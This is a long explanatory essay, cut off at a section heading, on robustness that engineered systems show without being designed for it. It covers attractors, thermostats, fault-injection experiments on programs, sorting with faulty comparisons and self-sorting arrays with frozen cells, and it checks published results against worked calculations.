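# Emergent problem-solving in engineered systems: robustness to disturbance that was not designed in

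## What it means for robustness not to be designed in

Engineers usually make a system robust by listing the faults they expect, adding spare parts or correcting rules, and testing the result. Some engineered systems also finish their task after a disturbance that nobody planned for. For example, a sorting program can put its numbers in order even though some of its elements cannot move, and a language model (a neural network trained to continue text) can still answer correctly after an experimenter removes one of its components. Researchers often describe such cases in terms of problem-solving and goals, but they disagree about how far those terms apply to machines.

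The contrast behind this language predates the machines. In *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), William James described how iron filings fly to a nearby magnet and stick to it, but if a card covers the poles, they press against the card forever and never travel round its edge. Romeo, separated from Juliet by a wall, climbs it or goes round. His end is fixed and he can change his path as often as he has to, whereas the filings' path is fixed and whether it leads to the magnet depends on luck. James made the same comparison between air bubbles, which stay trapped under an upturned jar of water although a short descent to the rim would free them, and a live frog, which explores until it gets out under the rim.

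From this he drew a criterion for the presence of mind: the pursuit of a future end with a choice of means. He also reported a version of the test that changes the animal's body instead of its surroundings. If acid is put on the right knee of a headless frog, the right foot wipes it off. If that foot is amputated, the frog will often use the left one. The physiologists Pflüger and Lewes argued that a mere trigger could not do this, since an unloaded right barrel does not make a gun's left barrel fire. James declined to say whether they were right. He noted that the stump sometimes only waves in the air, as one would expect if the response were merely triggered, and he did not report how often either result occurred.

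In James's examples, only living things get past the obstacle. Some engineered systems also get around obstacles or keep working with a part missing, even though they run on rules that people wrote or numbers that a training procedure set. Either some machines have what James's criterion is meant to identify, or reaching an end by a changed route is weaker evidence of it than he thought. Choosing between these depends on what produced the recovery, and describing that requires a few terms from dynamical systems theory.

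### A marble in a bowl

A *perturbation* is a change imposed on a system's state, parts or surroundings while the system runs. If the system is a marble resting in a glass bowl, flicking the marble changes the state, chipping the bowl changes a part, and tilting the table changes the surroundings. An *obstacle* is a perturbation that blocks the system's usual route, as the card and the wall do.

*Robustness* is the degree to which a system still reaches its normal outcome after a stated kind of perturbation. It always refers to a set of perturbations (Ay, 2020, *Ingredients for robustness*), and that set can be narrow. *Evolution and Detection of Genetic Robustness* (de Visser, Hermisson and colleagues, 2003) describes a fruit fly protein, Hsp90, that buffers the number of certain bristles against changes in the external environment but not against the random noise of the fly's own development.

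The marble returns after a flick because the bottom of the bowl is an *attractor*, a state or set of states towards which a system's dynamics carry it. *Dynamical properties and mechanisms of metastability* (Rossi, Budzinski and colleagues, 2023) explains the idea with a ball in a landscape of two wells separated by a hill. The ball's state consists of its position and velocity. Friction takes energy out of the ball, so it comes to rest at the bottom of one of the wells, and its starting state determines which one. An attractor's *basin of attraction* is the set of all states from which the system ends up at that attractor. In the single bowl, the basin includes the states produced by any flick too weak to send the marble over the rim, while a harder flick sends it to the floor, where it settles just as reliably.

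A *Lyapunov function* is a quantity that never rises as the system runs, so that its steady fall explains why the system settles. For the marble, total energy does this. Write m for the marble's mass, v for its speed, h for its height and g for the acceleration of gravity, and ignore its spin:

E = ½mv² + mgh

Gravity only trades one term for the other. Friction, if it pulls back with a force cv, drains energy at the rate

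dE/dt = −cv²

which is never positive. The energy therefore falls whenever the marble moves. It cannot fall below its value at the bottom, so the marble slows down and ends at the one place in the bowl where it can lie still. Nothing in the derivation mentions a destination. Friction acts on the marble's present speed and gravity on its present position, and the return follows.

The same derivation also predicts when the marble will fail to recover. If a small flat card stands upright in the bowl, facing the marble as it rolls down, the marble comes to rest against the card, just as the filings do. Every way around the card begins uphill, and a marble at rest has no energy to climb. A system can therefore recover from hundreds of flicks in any direction and still fail the first time an obstacle blocks its path.

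Samengo (2017) points out in *The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior* that when many starting states lead to one end state, the end state no longer shows where the system began, and that information has to pass to something outside the system. For the marble, it passes into the slight warming of the glass and air. The same is true of a football that ends up in the goal, so this transfer of information cannot by itself distinguish the two cases.

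### A thermostat

*Feedback* means using the current result to choose the next action, and a system without it is *open-loop*. The psychiatrist and cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby used a gas thermostat as an example in *Design for a Brain* (1952). A capsule swells as it warms and moves a lever, which controls the flow of gas to the flame that heats the capsule.

A simple calculation shows what the loop adds. Suppose a room loses heat in proportion to the difference between the inside and outside temperatures, and a heater with a fixed output holds it at 20 degrees when it is 0 outside. If the outside temperature falls to −10, the room cools to 10 and stays there. Each degree of cooling reduces the room's heat loss by a fixed amount. If the heater instead raises its output by nine times that amount for each degree the room is below 20, the room settles at 19 in the same weather.

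If someone opens the window for five minutes and then closes it, however, both rooms return to 20 degrees. The open-loop room does so because 20 degrees is its attractor, although the regulated room returns about ten times as fast. Recovery from a temporary disturbance therefore does not show that a system uses feedback, though a lasting change in conditions does distinguish these two heaters.

Some of James's contemporaries thought that no machine could do this. James quotes the philosopher Liebmann, who argued that a clock running fast obeys the same laws as a good one and cannot be supposed to notice its error. *Design for a Brain* replies that machines without feedback do act blindly and cannot correct their errors, but machines with feedback can. A radar-controlled searchlight, for example, turns to reduce the angle between its beam and the aircraft, so the beam follows if the aircraft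 swerves. Ashby called this goal-seeking "without introducing any metaphysical implications", and he also applied the word to the pendulum, whose restoring force always points to the centre.

That extension blurs a useful distinction between the marble and the thermostat. In both, a correcting influence depends on the present deviation, but the thermostat has one part that carries the measurement and another that acts on it, so an experimenter can disconnect them. Ashby traces the effects in a machine by holding all but two variables constant, varying one of the pair, and watching the other. If the experimenter clamps the capsule at the size it has at 20 degrees, the flame stays at one level whatever the weather, and the thermostat becomes an open-loop heater. The experimenter can't disconnect the marble's correction in this way without removing gravity or the bowl.

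Like the marble, though, the thermostat copes poorly with obstacles. If someone shuts off the gas, the room goes cold. The capsule still shrinks and the lever still moves, but the system has only one means of heating, and feedback does not supply another.

### Three degrees of "not designed in"

The thermostat's response to cold weather is planned, because that response is its purpose. The marble's return after a flick is entirely unplanned, because the glassblower made no provision for it. Trained systems fall between the two. A procedure adjusts many numbers until the system's output scores well, and no person writes the rules that produce that output. Designers can leave out a disturbance at three levels, and what a recovery shows depends on the level.

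Robustness is **neither specified nor trained** when no rule, training signal or test covers the perturbation and the system was not trained to produce the outcome either. This is the strict sense of "not designed in". The recovery must come from rules that someone wrote for another purpose, and an investigator can read those rules, change one and run the system again. The label describes where the recovery came from, not how sophisticated it is, so it applies even to the marble.

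Robustness is "not designed in" in a weaker sense when training rewards an outcome but not recovery from a disturbance. Suppose a heating controller is trained in simulation to hold a room at 20 degrees with the windows shut, and it brings the room back to 20 degrees after somebody opens one. Nobody asked for this recovery, but training searched through a huge number of possible controllers and kept one that delivers 20 degrees, so this weaker sense should be marked wherever it applies. The recovery is evidence about what training built, because a controller that had learned to replay a fixed heating schedule might score just as well with the windows shut, and only opening a window would reveal that it doesn't respond to the temperature. But it would be wrong to claim that the ability came from nowhere, since training selected for the outcome throughout.

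A system may have trained on disturbances similar to the one in the test. Suppose the simulation included windows left ajar, and the test opens one fully. If the system recovers, its learning has carried over from smaller disturbances to a larger one, and the difference between them shows how far. Only the robustness to that difference was not designed in. If the difference is small, ordinary learning explains the result.

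Biologists have argued for longer over a comparable problem. In yeast, according to de Visser and colleagues, up to half of the mutations that disable a gene hardly affect fitness under the growth conditions tested. They group theories of the origin of such robustness into three classes. It may be *adaptive*, if natural selection favoured the buffering itself. It may be *congruent*, a side effect of selection for robustness against something else, such as bad weather. Or it may be *intrinsic*, a consequence of selection for the trait's main function. For instance, the flow through a chain of enzymes levels off near its maximum, so losing some of one enzyme's activity changes little.

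Adaptive robustness corresponds loosely to designing for the disturbance, congruent robustness to encountering similar disturbances in training, and intrinsic robustness to rewarding only the outcome. The strict sense has no clear counterpart in biology, because every organism is a product of selection. The closest is a stronger use of "intrinsic" by some biologists, for robustness that complex networks would have regardless of their evolutionary history.

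The biological argument also shows that a plausible origin needs to be tested. If robustness to mutation were a by-product of coping with many environments, organisms that can grow on many foods should also withstand more genetic damage. *Environmental flexibility does not explain metabolic robustness* (2020) tested this on computer models of bacterial metabolism, comparing how easily mutations disable each network with the number of carbon sources it can live on, and found that the explanation failed. Similarly, finding similar disturbances in a neural network's training data does not establish that they caused its recovery. To establish that, someone would have to retrain the network without them. With large language models this is expensive, and outsiders seldom know the full training data, so placing a case at one of the three degrees is often provisional.

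### Emergence and goals

*Weak emergence* is behaviour of the whole that follows from the rules of the parts but can in practice be found only by running or simulating the system. A property can belong to the whole without being weakly emergent. *Design for a Brain* shows that a thermostat's stability belongs to no single part, and that two unstable systems can form a stable one when joined. But a designer who knows how each part affects the next can work out on paper whether the assembly will be stable.

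*Goal-directedness* is the property of acting so as to bring about a particular outcome, and theorists dispute what it requires. *Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent* (2026) discusses a 2023 proposal by Heylighen, who treats it as convergence to an attractor, but only in systems far from thermodynamic equilibrium. That condition excludes the ball in the bowl. Samengo argues that whether a system counts as goal-directed can depend on what one chooses to count as the agent.

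### Five questions for every case

Words like "robust" and "goal-directed" settle little until certain facts are in. Five questions collect them.

1. What did the designers specify, or the training reward?
2. What did the experimenters disturb?
3. How did they measure success?
4. What is the simplest mechanism that would be sufficient?
5. Does the system use the result of its own actions?

The answer to question 1 determines which of the three degrees applies to the case. It has to cover tests as well as rules, because a developer who discards every version that fails under some disturbance has designed for that disturbance, even without writing a rule for it.

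Question 2 covers the duration of a disturbance as well as its target. Rossi and colleagues imagine a demon that keeps kicking the ball in random directions. The ball stays near the bottom of one well for a long time before a chance run of kicks carries it over the hill into the other, so an observer who left early would have called it stable. Disabling a part can also do more than remove that part's contribution. According to *Design for a Brain*, fixing one variable of a stable system may make the rest of it unstable.

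*Degeneracy*, a paper on robustness in biology, argues that the word is meaningful only when researchers specify which function or state they measured and under what range of conditions. *On the functional diversity of dynamical behaviour*, a study of feedback in cells, reserves "stability" for keeping the same state and "robustness" for keeping the function, which a system may do by switching states. By these definitions, the marble is stable, and Romeo is robust if he reaches Juliet, even though he is in a quite different state on top of the wall than when walking down the street. Counts matter too. The headless frog "often" used its left foot and "sometimes" the stump, but those words could mean nine frogs in ten or four.

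The simplest sufficient mechanism is the hardest of the five to settle, because behaviour alone rarely decides it. Ashby observed that nobody could tell an automatic anti-aircraft gun from a manned one by watching it fire and correct its aim. It helps to compare the system with a *null model*, a simpler system without the claimed capacity, to see whether both would give the same measurements. If the water under the jar is stirred hard enough, for example, some of James's bubbles will be swept below the rim and escape without pursuing any end. So the frog's escape is not yet evidence that it chose its means. For that, the frog would have to get out faster, or by a more direct route, than it would by moving at random.

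To answer Question 5, the experimenter intervenes where possible, freezing the signal that indicates the result, as with the clamped capsule, and repeating the disturbance. If the system no longer recovers, it was using that signal. If it still recovers, either the dynamics were converging without the signal, as in the room with the fixed heater, or the information was arriving by another path.

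## Ordinary programs that give the right answer after a disturbance

Unplanned robustness seems unlikely in computer programs. In *On the cruelty of really teaching computing science* (1988), the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra argued that software lacks the link between small changes and small effects found in older tools. A violinist who slightly misplaces a finger plays slightly out of tune, and pressing a pencil a little harder gives a slightly thicker line. In software, he wrote, altering a single bit "can have the most drastic consequences".

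In *Correctness Attraction*, Danglot, Preux and colleagues (2016) measured how often this happens in ten Java programs of 42 to 568 lines. They wrapped every integer expression in a function that normally returns the value unchanged but can add one to it. A reference run counted how often the program evaluated each expression. They then reran the program once for every one of those evaluations, introducing a single momentary error by adding one only at that evaluation. A second series of runs flipped Boolean (true-or-false) expressions in the same way.

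Danglot and colleagues judged the results with an *oracle*, a procedure that decides whether an output is correct. Theirs checked the whole output. In the sorting program, for example, the array had to be in order and contain exactly the original elements. Of 2,917,701 disturbed runs, 1,977,199 (67.76%) ended with a correct output. The researchers call this recovery *correctness attraction*, by analogy with a basin of attraction.

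The average hides a large spread:

| Program | Task | Correct after adding one | Correct after flipping a Boolean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| canny | find edges in an image | 94% | 72% |
| laguerre | find the roots of a polynomial | 90% | 84% |
| lcs | find the longest common sequence | 89% | 55% |
| quicksort | sort integers | 77% | 47% |
| zip | compress text | 76% | 0.8% |
| sudoku | solve a Sudoku | 68% | 53% |
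| rsa | encrypt and decrypt | 54% | 50% |
| linreg | fit a linear regression | 47% | 0.04% |
| rc4 | encrypt and decrypt | 38% | 8% |
| md5 | compute a hash of a text | 29% | 1% |

The edge detector accounts for almost a quarter of all the runs, which raises the overall figure. Weighting every program equally gives averages of 66% for integers and 37% for Booleans. A program that tolerates one kind of error may not tolerate the other, as the compression program shows.

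The expressions within a program differ just as much. Adding one to the value of an integer expression in quicksort never broke the output for 19 of the 41 expressions, and always broke it for three. Dijkstra was right about those three, but the experiment contradicts the stronger idea that the slightest disturbance breaks software in general.

### A loop that repairs some of its errors

Danglot and colleagues illustrate the effect with a loop small enough to follow by hand. In simplified form it reads:

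```
acc = 0
for i = bound down to 1:
    acc = acc OR (i >> 2)
return acc
```

The operation `i >> 2` drops the last two binary digits of `i`, which divides it by four and ignores the remainder. OR switches on every binary digit of `acc` that is on in the new number and leaves the rest unchanged.

Suppose the input, `bound`, is 8. On the first pass, 8 becomes 2, so `acc` is 2 (binary 10). On the second, 7 becomes 1, and `acc` is 3 (binary 11). The remaining passes contribute only ones and zeros, so the output is 3.

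If the experimenter adds one to `i` on the first pass, 8 turns into 9, but both become 2, so the error never reaches `acc`. Adding one on the second pass turns 7 into 8, which becomes 2 instead of 1, so `acc` stays at 2 when it should be 3. But on the third pass 6 becomes 1, which switches on the missing digit, and `acc` is right from then on.

Danglot and colleagues tried this for inputs from 0 to 100 and report 5 failures in 4,950 disturbed runs. (4,950 is the number of runs for inputs 0 to 99, but input 100 adds no failures.) The failures occur at inputs 3, 7, 15, 31 and 63, always with the error on the first pass.

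All five follow from the code. Adding one changes the result of the division only when i is one less than a multiple of four, which is true in 1,225 of the runs. In the other 3,725, the division discards the error at once. When the result does change, `acc` receives the next higher number instead of the correct one, but the next pass supplies the correct number anyway. The extra number does no harm if an earlier pass already supplied it, which is always the case unless the error falls on the first pass. An error on the first pass does harm only if the extra number contains a binary digit that no later pass would switch on, which happens exactly when the input is one less than a power of two.

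For input 3, the numbers 3, 2 and 1 all become 0, so the right answer is 0. With the error, 3 turns into 4, and 4 becomes 1, which sets `acc` to 1. The later passes only OR `acc` with 0, so it stays 1.

So the loop restores missing digits but can't remove surplus ones. A process that compared `acc` with the right answer would correct both. The number of switched-off digits is a Lyapunov function because it never rises, but once there is a surplus digit, it falls just as steadily as the loop approaches the wrong answer. Testing only input 8 would not have revealed this.

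### Seven causes of a correct output

To find out why larger programs recover, Danglot and colleagues examined by hand 20 expressions that tolerated disturbance unusually well, two per program. They sorted the reasons into seven causes:

- *Natural randomization.* Several values serve equally well, and the programmer happened to pick one. Quicksort splits its list around a chosen element, the pivot, and any element will do.
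- *Potential alternative executions.* Another path through the code leads to the same result. The root finder tests whether it has found a root in two ways, and in most cases either test is sufficient.
- *Fixed point effect.* The program repeats a step until a condition holds, so an error only delays it. If one coefficient in the root finder misses an update, further rounds make up for it.
- *Extra resources.* The error reserves memory that nothing uses, such as an additional row in the Sudoku grid. Subtracting one at the same place broke the output every time.
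- *Relaxed problem.* The error makes the task easier. A Sudoku solver that ignores one of the given numbers still finds the original solution 99.67% of the time.
- *Nullified perturbation.* A later operation wipes out the difference. The edge detector averages brightness over groups of eight cells, and one slightly brighter pixel disappears in the average.
- *Overfit to input data.* The error would matter for other inputs. One loop in the hash program could stop early without harm on strings of 100 characters, but a string of 10,000 characters exposed the damage.

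The last of these isn't robustness, and Danglot and colleagues concede that it may inflate all their figures. They also chose to inspect the most tolerant expressions, so the list doesn't show how common each cause is.

Engineers call the sixth cause *error masking*, which means that a wrong intermediate value leaves no trace in the output. The program has to discard the particular difference that the error made, not just a lot of information. A hash function maps an unlimited number of texts onto a short string, but it also spreads every change in the text across the whole string. MD5, a hash function, comes last in the integer column.

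Only the fixed point effect clearly involves feedback. The root finder checks each guess and continues until one is good enough, much as the thermostat keeps the gas flowing until the capsule is warm. This check failed in a few runs, when the error happened to satisfy the stopping condition and the program returned a wrong root.

### Sorting with an unreliable comparison

A program that repeats the same work many times can also tolerate recurring errors. In *Beyond Efficiency* (2013), an article in Communications of the ACM, David Ackley had three algorithms sort a shuffled pack of 52 cards. All three relied on a component that compared two cards and gave a random answer 10% of the time. Bubble sort passes over the list repeatedly, swapping neighbours that are out of order. Quicksort compares every card with one chosen card, divides the pack into lower and higher cards, and sorts each part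 the same way. Merge sort sorts small groups and merges them into larger ones.

Ackley scored each result by adding up the cards' distances from their proper places. A pack in reverse order scores 1,352, and a shuffled pack scores about 900 on average. Across 1,000 packs, bubble sort made by far smaller errors than merge sort and quicksort, although it is the slowest of the three on long lists. Beechly (2024) repeated the test and reported average scores of 4 for bubble sort, 201 for merge sort and 202 for quicksort in *tensort*, the documentation of a hobbyist's sorting library.

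*Resilient Computing with Reinforcement Learning on a Dynamical System* (2018) reports the same ordering for lists of 100 numbers with 5% of comparisons faulty. Bubble sort's average error was 8.9 and quicksort's was 255.8, on a different scale from Ackley's. The faults quadrupled the number of times bubble sort moved an element, from about 2,470 to 9,840, because it kept repairing the errors they caused. Quicksort made no such repairs, and its moves fell slightly, from 847 to 816.

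Suppose quicksort is sorting the 13 cards of one suit, with the 7 as its pivot. If the comparison wrongly puts the king below the 7, the king goes into the lower part, and quicksort never compares it with the cards from 8 to queen. The king ends up in front of six cards that should precede it. *How Much Does One Wrong Answer Cost?* (2026), an analysis of algorithms that get unreliable answers from a language model, proves that if all other comparisons are correct, the number of pairs that one wrong comparison with the pivot puts out of order equals the difference between the card's and the pivot's positions in the true ranking. For a small, fixed error rate, the expected number of pairs out of order therefore grows roughly with the square of the list's length.

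A wrong swap in bubble sort puts only one pair of cards out of order, because the two cards are neighbours, and a later pass can undo it. When comparisons are correct, every swap reduces the number of out-of-order pairs by exactly one, so that number is a Lyapunov function for the sort. Faults occasionally raise it, and the next passes lower it again. Bubble sort uses feedback, since each swap depends on the order that earlier swaps produced, but each step compares only two cards. Ackley remarks that nobody designed the algorithm to be robust.

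Repetition also helps quicksort and merge sort, as expected if repetition is what helps bubble sort. When Ackley repeated each comparison six times and took the most common answer, both became competitive with bubble sort. They were no longer competitive when he also made the component "sticky", so that half the time it repeated its previous answer. Without the added repetition, bubble sort's error rose to nearly 90, while quicksort's exceeded 550 and merge sort's exceeded 650. With six repetitions, the errors for quicksort and merge sort still exceeded 250. Beechly again found similar errors: 97 for bubble sort and 747 for merge sort.

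Rechecking can do only so much when a faulty comparison gives the same wrong answer every time it is repeated. *Sorting with Recurrent Comparison Errors* (2017) proves that, with such comparisons, the expected total displacement grows at least in proportion to the length of the list, whatever the algorithm.

Slowness alone doesn't make a sorting algorithm robust. In a test of eight algorithms on the personal blog anirudhajith, bubble sort came third and insertion sort last, although both need a number of steps that grows with the square of the list's length. Insertion sort may have done worse because it places each element once and doesn't return to it. The ranking also depends on the kind of fault. *Robustness versus Performance in Sorting and Tournament Algorithms* (Elmenreich, 2009) rated merge sort a good compromise between accuracy and number of comparisons, but under Ackley's faults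 merge sort did no better than quicksort.

### Changing the program itself

In *Software Mutational Robustness*, Schulte, Fry and colleagues (2012) permanently changed the code itself. They copied, deleted or swapped randomly chosen statements or machine instructions in 22 programs. They changed only code that the programs' tests run, because a change to unused code would pass trivially. On average, 36.8% of the altered versions still passed every test, and the lowest figure for any program was 21.2%.

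Some of these mutations are obviously harmless. For example, quicksort sorts the lower part and then the upper part, and swapping those two statements doesn't change the result. Bubble sort tolerates failed comparisons much better than quicksort does, but it has no advantage with source-code mutations, where 27.3% of its mutants passed, compared with 28.9% for quicksort.

A program can pass its tests without being correct, and how often this happens depends on the tests. When Schulte and colleagues required only that a bubble sort mutant compile and run without crashing, 84.8% passed, but more than half of all the mutants ran to the end and failed to sort properly. The real tests seem to close this gap. They inspected 35 bubble sort mutants that had passed the real tests, and all 35 were valid sorting programs. Twelve differed from the original only in the spaces they printed, and ten changed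 internal variables in ways that never affected the result.

Bubble sort is easy to test thoroughly, though, because ten well-chosen tests can exercise every line. The larger programs had less complete tests, and their results varied with the tests used. For the audio encoder oggenc, 22.1% of the machine-code mutants passed one set of ten tests, and 72.3% passed another set of forty. The second set also ran more of the code, so the mutations were in different places, but a threefold difference makes it hard to treat either number as a property of the program.

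In another experiment, Schulte and colleagues planted five bugs in each of 11 programs and generated 5,000 mutants per program that passed the existing tests. For 12 of the 55 bugs, at least one mutant happened to contain a repair. The other 43 bugs remained in all 5,000 mutants, undetected by the tests. As Dijkstra also said in the same lecture, testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence.

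The checks in *Correctness Attraction* are stronger because they cover the whole output, but they too apply only to the inputs tried, generally 20 per program. A figure such as 67.76% therefore means "correct on these inputs after this error". With quicksort, setting a value to zero instead of adding one lowered the share of correct outputs from 77% to 63%.

### A baseline for stronger claims

Strictly speaking, nobody designed in any of this robustness. The programs recover because some of their operations discard differences and because they repeat some steps that they would repeat even without a disturbance.

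It even satisfies a loose reading of James's criterion. Every Boolean expression in Danglot and colleagues' version of quicksort controls a loop or a branch, so flipping its value sends the program down a different path, and 47% of those runs still end with a sorted array. For example, if an inner loop stops too early, the program makes more recursive calls. The program reaches the same end by a different path, as with Romeo at the wall. But the experimenter's flip determined the path, and nothing in the program's 42 lines compares one path with another.

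A short program that has no goal might therefore give a correct result after a disturbance, even in two thirds of trials. That percentage doesn't transfer to other systems, because it depends on the size and location of the error and on the inputs. But an ordinary algorithm put through the same faults can serve as a null model for stronger claims, such as those about sorting by autonomous cells.

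## Arrays that sort themselves around broken elements

The faulty comparisons in Ackley's test were temporary, so a later pass could undo the damage. *Classical Sorting Algorithms as a Model of Morphogenesis* (Zhang, Goldstein and Levin, 2024) reports a harder test, in which some elements of a self-sorting array are permanently broken. The experiment is a deliberately simple model of how tissues find their places. For example, tadpoles with scrambled facial features rearrange them correctly as they turn into frogs. An undiscovered mechanism could always be responsible in living tissue, but a sorting program is short enough to read in full.

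A conventional sorting program has one controller that compares the elements and moves them. Here each of 100 elements, or *cells*, holds a fixed number and runs its own copy of a local rule, in parallel with the others. Zhang and colleagues wrote three such "cell-view" rules:

- *Bubble.* A cell compares its number with those of both neighbours. It swaps with the left neighbour if its own number is smaller, and with the right neighbour if its own number is larger.
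- *Insertion.* A cell swaps with its left neighbour if its own number is smaller, but only once all the cells to its left are in order.
- *Selection.* A cell has a target position, which is at first the far left. If the cell there has a larger number, the two swap, however far apart they are. If it has a smaller number, the target moves one place to the right.

Some cells are "frozen", meaning they never start a swap. An active cell can still swap with a *movable* frozen cell, but an *immovable* one stays in place for the whole run. The rules include nothing about frozen cells, so any robustness to them is not designed in, in the strict sense.

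*Monotonicity error* is the count of cells whose number is smaller than their left neighbour's. *Sortedness* is the percentage of cells whose number is larger than their left neighbour's, with the first cell counted as in order. If all 100 numbers differ, the two measures are equivalent, so an error of 2 means a sortedness of 98%.

Zhang and colleagues found that the cell-view versions made fewer errors than the traditional ones with either kind of frozen cell. They give these averages over 100 runs for two of the three rules:

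| Frozen cells | Bubble, movable | Selection, movable | Bubble, immovable | Selection, immovable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 2.24 | 1.91 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 4.36 | 3.72 | 1.96 |
| 3 | 2.64 | 13.24 | 5.37 | 2.91 |

Errors of two or three in 100 cells look like near-perfect recovery. Whether the cells got around the obstacle is another matter.

### What a frozen cell blocks

Zhang and colleagues don't derive these figures from the rules, but for bubble sort a short calculation is enough.

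When two neighbouring cells are out of order, either can start the swap, so if one is frozen but movable, the other starts it. One movable frozen cell should therefore cause no errors, and it caused none. Two such cells can't swap with each other, and because cells move only by swapping with a neighbour, they can never pass each other. If the larger one starts on the left, as it does half the time, the sort ends with the two side by side in the wrong order. Two movable frozen cells should therefore leave 0.5 errors on average, and three should leave 1, with a maximum of 2.

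The reported averages are 0.8 and 2.64. An average can't exceed the maximum, so either the program stopped before the cells had finished or it did something the published rules leave out.

The same reasoning may explain why the traditional version did worse. As the paper describes it, the controller picks the larger cell of a pair and moves it to the right. If only that cell counts as starting the swap, the swap fails when that cell is frozen. Under the cell-view rule, the other cell can start the swap instead, but a central controller could use either cell too. The advantage would then come from having a second cell that can start the swap, not from the lack of a controller.

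An immovable cell takes part in no swaps, so in bubble sort nothing can pass it. It divides the array into two parts, and each part sorts itself separately. Suppose the 4 is frozen here:

```
start:  6 2 5 [4] 7 1 3
end:    2 5 6 [4] 1 3 7
```

The 1 belongs at the far left, but it stops beside the 4 and stays there. Two errors remain, one on each side of the frozen cell.

In a longer array, two errors are almost certain. If m cells lie to the left of the frozen one, the largest of them ends up next to it. That cell is out of order unless the frozen cell has the largest number of all m + 1, so the chance of an error on this side is m/(m + 1). The same holds on the right. Averaging over every possible position of the frozen cell in an array of N cells gives

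expected errors = 2(1 − H/N), where H = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N

For 100 cells, this comes to 1.90 errors, against the reported 1.91. The same calculation gives 3.67 errors for two frozen cells and 5.35 for three, against the reported 3.72 and 5.37. Cutting the array into pieces is therefore enough to explain the results for immovable cells in bubble sort.

The low error counts also understate how much disorder remains. An *inversion* is any pair of cells in the wrong order, whether or not they are neighbours. A shuffled array of 100 cells has 2,475 inversions on average. If the frozen cell sits in the middle, about 1,275 of them remain, because no cell can cross to the other half. Sortedness is then about 98%, even though about half the original inversions are still there. If the frozen cell's position is random, about a third remain.

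These calculations apply only to sorting by swaps between neighbours. Cells that follow the selection rule can swap over any distance, so they can jump over an immovable cell. If the active cells end up in order among themselves, each frozen cell causes at most one error, because it is a single number in an otherwise sorted row. This fits the reported 1.0, 1.96 and 2.91. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a cell holding a 3 goes to the fourth position because its target, the third, is blocked.

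This is a real detour, though nobody wrote it for broken cells. The rule for moving the target was there to handle ordinary conflicts, when a smaller number occupies the place, and it responds to a frozen cell in the same way. The detour has limits, since movable frozen cells disrupt selection sort far more than bubble sort. The error jumps from 4.36 with two movable frozen cells to 13.24 with three, and the paper doesn't explain why.

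The insertion rule is harder to reconcile with the results. Read literally, it means that an immovable cell that is out of order would stop every cell to its right from ever moving, which would leave more than 20 errors on average. But Zhang and colleagues report that bubble sort had the most errors of the three rules with immovable cells, so insertion sort must have had fewer than bubble sort's 1.91. Perhaps the program ignores frozen cells when it checks whether the cells to the left are in order.

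### Steps that look like retreats

Zhang and colleagues put more weight on the finding that sortedness sometimes falls during a run before it rises. They call this *delayed gratification*, the ability to move temporarily away from a goal in order to gain later. In James's comparison, Romeo can do this but the filings can't. Zhang and colleagues argue that a pure strategy of minimizing error can't produce it either.

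Bubble sort does it with four cells and no obstacle at all:

| Order | Ascending neighbour pairs | Sortedness | Inversions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 4 1 2 | 2 | 75% | 4 |
| 3 1 4 2 | 1 | 50% | 3 |
| 1 3 4 2 | 2 | 75% | 2 |
| 1 3 2 4 | 2 | 75% | 1 |
| 1 2 3 4 | 3 | 100% | 0 |

The first swap lowers sortedness from 75% to 50%, but it and every later swap remove exactly one inversion, as correct swaps do in ordinary bubble sort, because swapping two neighbours doesn't change their order relative to any other cell. The number of inversions is therefore a Lyapunov function here too, and it falls with every swap.

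At the start, 4 and 1 are the only neighbours in the wrong order, so the rule allows no other swap. The cells therefore have no more direct route available than the apparent detour.

Sortedness falls whenever the numbers on either side of the swapped pair lie between the two being swapped, as 3 and 2 lie between 1 and 4. In a freshly shuffled array, this is true of one in six of the possible swaps away from the ends. These falls can add up. Suppose an array starts with the numbers 51 to 100 in order, followed by 1 to 50 in order. Every number is 50 places from where it belongs, but the array's sortedness is 99% because sortedness depends only on how neighbours compare. If every out-of-order pair of neighbours swaps at once in each round, sortedness drops to 50% after 49 rounds, even though the number of inversions falls from 2,500 to 1,275.

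The paper's efficiency data support this account. If every swap removes one inversion, sorting a shuffled array by neighbour swaps must take 2,475 swaps on average, however they are directed. Without frozen cells, cell-view bubble sort averaged 2,448.8 swaps and cell-view insertion sort averaged 2,482.8, both within the range expected from 100 random arrays. A real retreat would have required extra swaps, and these averages are too close to 2,475 to include more than a few. This also explains why Zhang and colleagues found no significant difference in swaps between the traditional and cell-view versions of these two algorithms.

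They did anticipate part of the problem. A random walker also moves away from its goal at times, they point out, so delayed gratification counts as problem-solving only if it responds to barriers. They therefore compared their index of delayed gratification across runs with different numbers of frozen cells:

| Frozen cells | Bubble | Insertion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.24 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 0.29 | 1.13 |
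| 2 | 0.32 | 1.15 |
| 3 | 0.37 | 1.19 |

From this they conclude that the two algorithms "do more backtracking when faced with defective cells". But the index divides the gain in sortedness after a drop by the size of the drop, so it doesn't measure the amount of backtracking. If sortedness falls by 10 points and then rises by 12, the index is 1.2 according to one of the paper's figures, and 0.2 according to its methods section, which subtracts the drop from the gain first. By either definition, a larger drop followed by the same gain lowers the index. The formula also covers only one drop and one recovery, and the paper doesn't explain how the many drops in a run combine into a single number.

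Much of the effect is present even with no frozen cells. Bubble sort already has about two thirds of the score it reaches with three frozen cells, and insertion sort has over 90%. The traditional versions of both algorithms show the same upward trend, so the trend doesn't depend on autonomous cells. Selection sort, the only one of the three algorithms whose cells can get past an immovable cell, shows no clear trend.

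Bubble sort's index rises by half, which still needs an explanation. The rise can't reflect real retreats, because every swap still removes an inversion when some cells are frozen, but this inversion argument doesn't predict the size of the index. The index may depend on the length of the stretch being sorted, which immovable cells shorten, or it may rise because frozen cells change the order of swaps.

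A null model with no barriers could test whether shorter stretches and delays explain the rise in the index from 0.24 to about 0.37. For immovable cells, an experimenter could cut ordinary arrays where the frozen cells would have been, sort the pieces separately, and calculate the index for the pieces together. For movable cells, every cell could stay active while randomly chosen pairs missed as many turns as a frozen cell causes its neighbours to miss. If the index still rose to about 0.37, the rise would not be evidence of going around defects. If it stayed near 0.24, the frozen cells would have some effect beyond shortening stretches and causing delays.

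### Clustering of cells that share a rule

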